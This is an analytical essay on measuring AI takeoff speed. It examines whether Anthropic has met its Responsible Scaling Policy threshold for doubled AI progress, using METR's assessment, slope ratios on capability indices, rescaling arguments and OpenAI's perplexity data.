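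The software models already include this effect, in β, and test whether growth in AI labour outpaces it. Thorstad would reply that a favourable balance today need not last. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who made no comparable invention. Thorstad objects that this comparison samples a single moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The objection is fair, and Ord's mathematics supports it, since the condition for growth to infinity applies to all future levels. It is a stronger reason to doubt a long explosion than to doubt a burst of several years' worth of progress.

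If a bottleneck keeps one tenth of a process from speeding up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. Such a limit would stop an explosion, as Thorstad argues, but Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear growth in performance, citing Elo ratings in chess and Go among other measures. This argument depends on the scale, because linear growth in Elo ratings is exponential growth in playing strength, as Ord notes. Playing strength therefore meets Thorstad's challenge to defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. But this gives the hypothesis little support, since taking the logarithm of strength makes the growth linear again. Thorstad's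 better question is why a given increase in "intelligence" should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI. The software models avoid this question by measuring efficiency in units of research labour from the start.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the singularity*, answer recent critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model of software progress.

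A commenter on their paper questioned whether twice as many AI researchers means twice as much research, because copies of one system share the same blind spots and asking five instances of ChatGPT for ideas doesn't make the ideas five times as good. An author replied with a thought experiment about copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to take weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company made up entirely of Avas to be brittle.

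The disagreement can be expressed in the model as an exponent γ, with research labour growing as A^γ instead of A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(γλ−β), and an explosion requires r to exceed 1/γ. The author is confident that γ is close to 1. If it were 0.5, r would have to exceed 2, which is higher than every central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. But part of the commenter's worry may already be included in λ, which covers duplicated work, and counting it twice would make an explosion look too unlikely.

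### Time between milestones

Takeoff can also be defined as the time between two milestones. Davidson's main measure in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* is how long AI takes to go from being readily able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being readily able to do them all. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten.

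*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, uses a longer series of milestones. A superhuman coder matches the best human programmers but may be worse at judging which research is worth doing. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at every part of AI research, and a superintelligent AI researcher is far better. According to Davidson and Houlden, the median forecast was eight months from the superhuman coder to the superintelligent researcher, and another five months to AI that is superintelligent in every cognitive field.

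These gaps are times between milestones, so measuring them requires only the order of the systems and their dates. But whether a drop from eight months to five is an acceleration depends on how much progress each gap covers. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first covers about six years of progress at recent rates and the second perhaps four. On those figures, the pace is nearly constant, at 0.75 and 0.8 years of progress per month.

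Some milestones also depend on an unstated choice of scale. *AI 2027* defines the superintelligent researcher as being ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company. Suppose the best researcher is ten times as productive as the median one. The superintelligent researcher is then 28 times as productive as the median if the gap is measured as a difference, and 1,000 times as productive if it is measured as a ratio. Davidson and Houlden measure the gap by rank, treating the median researcher as roughly the thousandth best in the world, which gives a third distance. The forecast of eight months therefore refers to a different event under each measure.

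Percentages of tasks have a related problem, because the result depends on what one counts. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. An "80% automated" milestone had therefore been reached for code while still being far off for supervised research and development work. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, warns that automation of the messy, long-running parts of AI research could lag behind automation of programming by many years. A 100% milestone is especially fragile because its date depends entirely on the last task to be automated.

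Measuring the time between milestones also requires knowing when each was reached. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. If observers can date each of two milestones only to within three months either way, and they measure a gap of eight months, the true gap could be anywhere from two to fourteen months.

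Forecasts made in 2026 put some of these milestones close. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Cotra calculates that if the recent speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year of November 2026, much earlier than the *AI 2027* team had projected. Each forecast dates only one milestone, so calculating a takeoff speed from it would also require the date of an earlier milestone, defined and verified in the same way.

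## Anthropic's threshold for progress twice as fast

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before. Most other claims about the pace of AI progress don't commit anyone to anything. The main public evidence on whether Anthropic has reached the threshold is a ratio of two slopes on a version of the Epoch index, so the answer depends on whether an index point represents the same amount of progress before and after the change of pace.

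### The rule and its earlier versions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

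- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

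The policy pairs this threshold with stronger precautions, such as central logs of all critical AI development work and external review of the company's risk reports.

In a footnote, Anthropic defines a doubled rate as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, because compute and the efficiency of methods each tripled, it would now have to grow about 81-fold a year. This definition is meaningful on a log-interval scale because it still holds if an analyst changes the reference method and so raises effective compute to some power r. The growth factors become 9^r and 81^r, and the second is still the square of the first.

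An earlier version of the threshold, from March 2025, was a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling", according to Anthropic's change log (2026). In February 2026 it became the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified capabilities. The February wording also left open which two years to use, even though the pace varied during that period, with a 13-month pause on Epoch's index after GPT-4. The current baseline is the fastest sustained pace, which is better because ordinary progress can't count as a doubling just by being compared with a slow stretch.

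The two comparisons in the first condition need different scales. Suppose Anthropic took one year to get from one level of capability to another and would have needed two years without AI. Both times cover the same levels, so the scale only has to rank levels in order, but nobody can observe how long the company would have taken without AI. The pace in an earlier period can be observed, but it covers lower levels, so comparing it with today's pace requires a scale whose units are equal across both ranges.

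### Mythos and the slope ratio

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch index, AECI. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report released with the model) gave a slope ratio, the recent slope of the company's best scores divided by the earlier slope. A line through the scores of eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend.

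Because only one model is well above the old trend line, the slope ratio depends mostly on where an analyst places the bend. If the bend is six months before Mythos, the new line must rise 25 points a year to reach it, which is 1.9 times the old pace. If the bend is two months before, the line must rise 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old pace.

People disagreed about whether Mythos was a one-off rise or the start of a new trend. Mythos seemed to belong to a new tier of models larger than Opus, so a bigger training run could have produced the gain. The next Opus model, 4.7, supported this explanation. Faster progress in methods should have raised its score too, but it scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, which was within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos and so set no record.

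One reply is that a model cannot speed up research as soon as it exists, because researchers need time to learn to use it and the models they improve with its help take months to train. Opus 4.7 may have come too early to benefit.

Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But Anthropic's newest unreleased models scored too high to fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

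### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the scores of those internal models on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

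Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what the redacted evidence was. Outsiders can therefore check the index scores, but they have to trust METR for much of the case for its conclusions.

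METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny lists the main results.

| Analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

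METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Anthropic had come close to declaring the threshold met before METR published. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section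 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from the published report that the company has already crossed it. The index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable analyses, so it cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. The published scores are therefore compatible with Anthropic not yet having met the threshold, being about to meet it, or having already met it.

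### A jump with a smaller change of slope

METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change of slope, but there could have been both. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refits METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos.

On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. A jump of 4.5 points and a slope of 24.5 points a year would produce the same 29-point gain in the first year. In the second year, a line that bends to the steeper slope gains another 29 points, while the line with the jump gains 24.5. The two descriptions of the past therefore give different forecasts, and only the bent line comes close to a lasting doubling.

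A jump might fit two years' progress into one, which could satisfy the policy's footnote. But a jump that came from a larger training run would fail the second condition, because AI would not have caused it and continuing the trend would not lead to more acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule out this cause. dprkay points out that the finding may mean only that compute has not been growing faster over time, in which case one model could still have received an unusually large share.

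The same post gives a reason not to rely too much on any of these trend lines. Since the break, the trend is 34.8 points a year for the models other than Mythos, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. The two slopes cannot both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which would make part of their steeper slope temporary. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

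### The rescaling that removes the break

All of these estimates assume that AECI points are equal units. Let c₀ be Anthropic's best score when the slope changed in October 2025. The following rescaling keeps all lower scores as they are and shrinks every distance above c₀:

f(c) = c, for c ≤ c₀

f(c) = c₀ + (c − c₀)/1.9, for c > c₀.

This function is strictly increasing, so every model keeps its rank, but the later slope falls from 29 points a year to 15 and the break disappears. Someone who prefers this scale is claiming that a point above c₀ represents about half as much capability as a point below it. In the equation behind the index, the benchmarks for stronger models would then have slopes nearly twice as steep as the fitted ones.

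METR's own analysis suggests that such a claim is not far-fetched. Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider interval of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no change in the rate of progress, while 2.9 would mean it nearly tripled. More precise scores would narrow only the first interval, so better testing of the same kind would not settle whether the rate doubled.

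The choice of baseline adds to this uncertainty. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. If that pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, the same recent slope would give a ratio of 1.6.

### OpenAI's break and Anthropic's

A rescaling that removes the break from Anthropic's series has to apply to every other developer too. After METR's report came out, a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the Epoch index by company. The slope of OpenAI's series roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and the series then rose in a fairly straight line. Anthropic's series had no such change in 2024, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry-wide break in 2024 therefore came mainly from OpenAI, and the break in METR's report is visible on the ordinary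 index without internal data.

Looking at companies separately also avoids a problem with totals and frontiers, which can accelerate even if no company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in revenue, which has no scale problem. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share increased.

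The next table uses round, made-up slopes to show the effect of measuring both companies on one scale. OpenAI's series bends at a score of 127 and Anthropic's at 150.

| Scale | OpenAI: below 127, 127–150, above 150 | Anthropic: below 127, 127–150, above 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Index as published | 8, 16, 16 points a year | 10, 10, 20 points a year |
| Distances above 127 halved | 8, 8, 8 | 10, 5, 10 |
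| Distances above 150 halved | 8, 16, 8 | 10, 10, 10 |

Halving the distances above 127 straightens OpenAI's series, but Anthropic's then slows down and later recovers. If we instead halve the distances above 150, Anthropic's series becomes straight, but OpenAI's has a burst followed by a slowdown. No rescaling straightens both, because the two series differ by more than a time shift or a constant difference in speed. If the real series have this pattern, a distorted scale cannot explain both breaks, so at least one company changed its pace.

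Passage times make the comparison more exact. In the example, OpenAI takes 17 months to go from 127 to 150 and Anthropic takes 28, or 1.6 times as long. From 150 to 170, OpenAI takes 15 months and Anthropic takes 12, or 0.8 times as long. Anthropic's pace relative to OpenAI's has therefore doubled. This holds under any increasing rescaling, because both companies crossed the same levels.

This test cannot establish which company's pace changed. On the scale with distances above 150 halved, Anthropic's pace is constant and OpenAI's falls, so Anthropic's faster relative pace comes entirely from OpenAI's slowdown. The real data are also sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. The test doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation either. If the index has come to depend more on programming, a strength of Claude models, that alone could bend Anthropic's series.

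### Reasoning models or automated research

Even if the break at Anthropic is real, something other than AI assistance could have caused it. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit AI assistance for Anthropic's break when nobody did so for OpenAI's very similar break a year earlier. Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's break. The usual explanation for it is large-scale reinforcement learning, which trained models to reason before answering. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit later.

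OpenAI's slope stayed high for more than a year after its break, apparently without much help from AI. This weakens the argument that a new training method would bring only a single gain, and that a lasting increase in slope requires a lasting cause, such as AI that keeps improving research. A steeper slope that continues into late 2026 could therefore have either cause.

METR's account deserves some weight because METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. But Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as a major factor, and that another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted.

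Data from OpenAI give another reason to doubt that AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's progress. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that if it had, OpenAI should show a large effect too, since its models are not far behind. OpenAI's researchers used roughly ten times as many coding tokens in November as in July, and code per contributor rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is some evidence against a large effect, though the number could also have levelled off because researchers ran out of computing power or ran better experiments.

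The policy only requires AI to be a plausible and substantial contributor to the doubling. METR's tentative figure of 80% would meet that requirement even if the true share were much lower. The size of the speed-up is harder to establish.

### Cotra's step from progress to labour

Cotra argues in four steps that if AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast.

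1. Effective compute is growing at twice its earlier rate, in logarithms.
2. Training compute is not growing faster, so better methods must supply all of the increase. Cotra assumes that they improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
3. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. With compute on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.
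4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the same pace requires still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain here to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

METR measured capability in AECI points. The first step, from a doubled AECI slope to a doubled growth rate of effective compute, holds only if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points at every level. The later steps magnify any error in this assumption. Suppose compute and methods contributed equally before the speed-up. If overall progress then becomes s times as fast while compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve 2s − 1 times as fast, and labour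 must rise by a factor of (2s − 1)².

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in methods | Labour gain before step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore becomes 1.4 to 23 for research labour. These figures attribute the whole speed-up to extra labour, so the range for AI's contribution alone would start even lower.

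The second step also requires a stable division of effective compute between training compute and methods, but that division can depend on the size of the run and the reference method. The third and fourth steps need no scale of capability, because hours of labour and amounts of compute are on ratio scales, but they do depend on assumptions about research. If labour counted for only a third of research input, as in an estimate by Ho and Whitfill, the third step would require cubing the speed-up in methods instead of squaring it, and a speed-up of 2.8 would take 22 times as much labour.

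Cotra finds it notable that Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, an average speed-up of about 12 times from the company's best internal model. But the number came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. When people answer, they may also be thinking of the tasks that AI does well.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would value AI assistance as much as having its technical staff work without AI but do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The paper calls a gain that large from Anthropic's AI very unlikely. Kwa (2026) estimated the gain from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was worth as much as before, Kwa's economic models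 all imply that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about each line's value is doubtful, since AI can make code longer. Even so, a more than twofold gain is easier to defend than a tenfold one.

### OpenAI's other break

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that shows a much larger change than the index. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers share their models' perplexity and use it to set common safety standards. Perplexity reflects how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a bent line to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until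 February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Rescaling loss can't make it match the index, because models with the same loss would still get the same score. The two measures must therefore reflect different attributes. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the stage of training that this loss measures.

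The change in loss need not mean that AI had begun to speed up research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. METR later proposed an explanation for why the trend in the capability indices did not change at the same time, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from writing several tokens before answering, an ability that loss on single tokens does not measure.

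A rule that requires "double the rate of progress" must therefore specify both an attribute and a scale. OpenAI's loss would easily meet a twofold threshold, but its index scores show no comparable break in 2026.

### Restating the threshold

Anthropic could keep the factor of two and make the rule less dependent on index units. The easiest change would be to fix the benchmarks and baseline period in advance, calculate the slope ratio under several assumptions about task difficulty, and state how many of the ratios must reach 2. Requiring all of them to reach it would make the threshold almost impossible to meet on current evidence. If one were enough, false alarms would be frequent, though that may be acceptable if the first response is an external review.

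A stronger version would compare how long teams take to make the same progress. Anthropic could give matched teams with equal computing power the same research goal, such as halving the compute needed to reach a particular level of performance. One team would use the newest models and the other would work without AI. If they took 10 and 30 days respectively, AI made that work three times as fast, regardless of the scale used to measure capability. This would be direct evidence about the pace without AI, which the policy already asks Anthropic to estimate. The trials would also test whether AI caused a speedup, which slopes cannot do. However, they would be expensive, and short projects may be a poor guide to work that takes many months.

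To measure overall progress, Anthropic could return to effective compute, keeping the reference method, tests and training run size fixed. The footnote's squaring rule would then apply directly, and a power transformation would not affect it. A comparison at one size would not capture improvements that appear only in larger runs, so Anthropic would need to repeat it at several sizes.

Another option is to replace the rate with a level. An ordinal scale is enough to tell whether a model has passed a fixed level, and the policy's other route, models that could replace the whole research staff, already uses a level. OpenAI's proposal would have developers stop at agreed levels of loss and other measures until they have reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research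 tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers could hold loss constant and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can raise capability and has alignment problems of its own. A limit on loss would therefore need to be combined with limits on what the finished model can do, such as completing specified research projects without human help.
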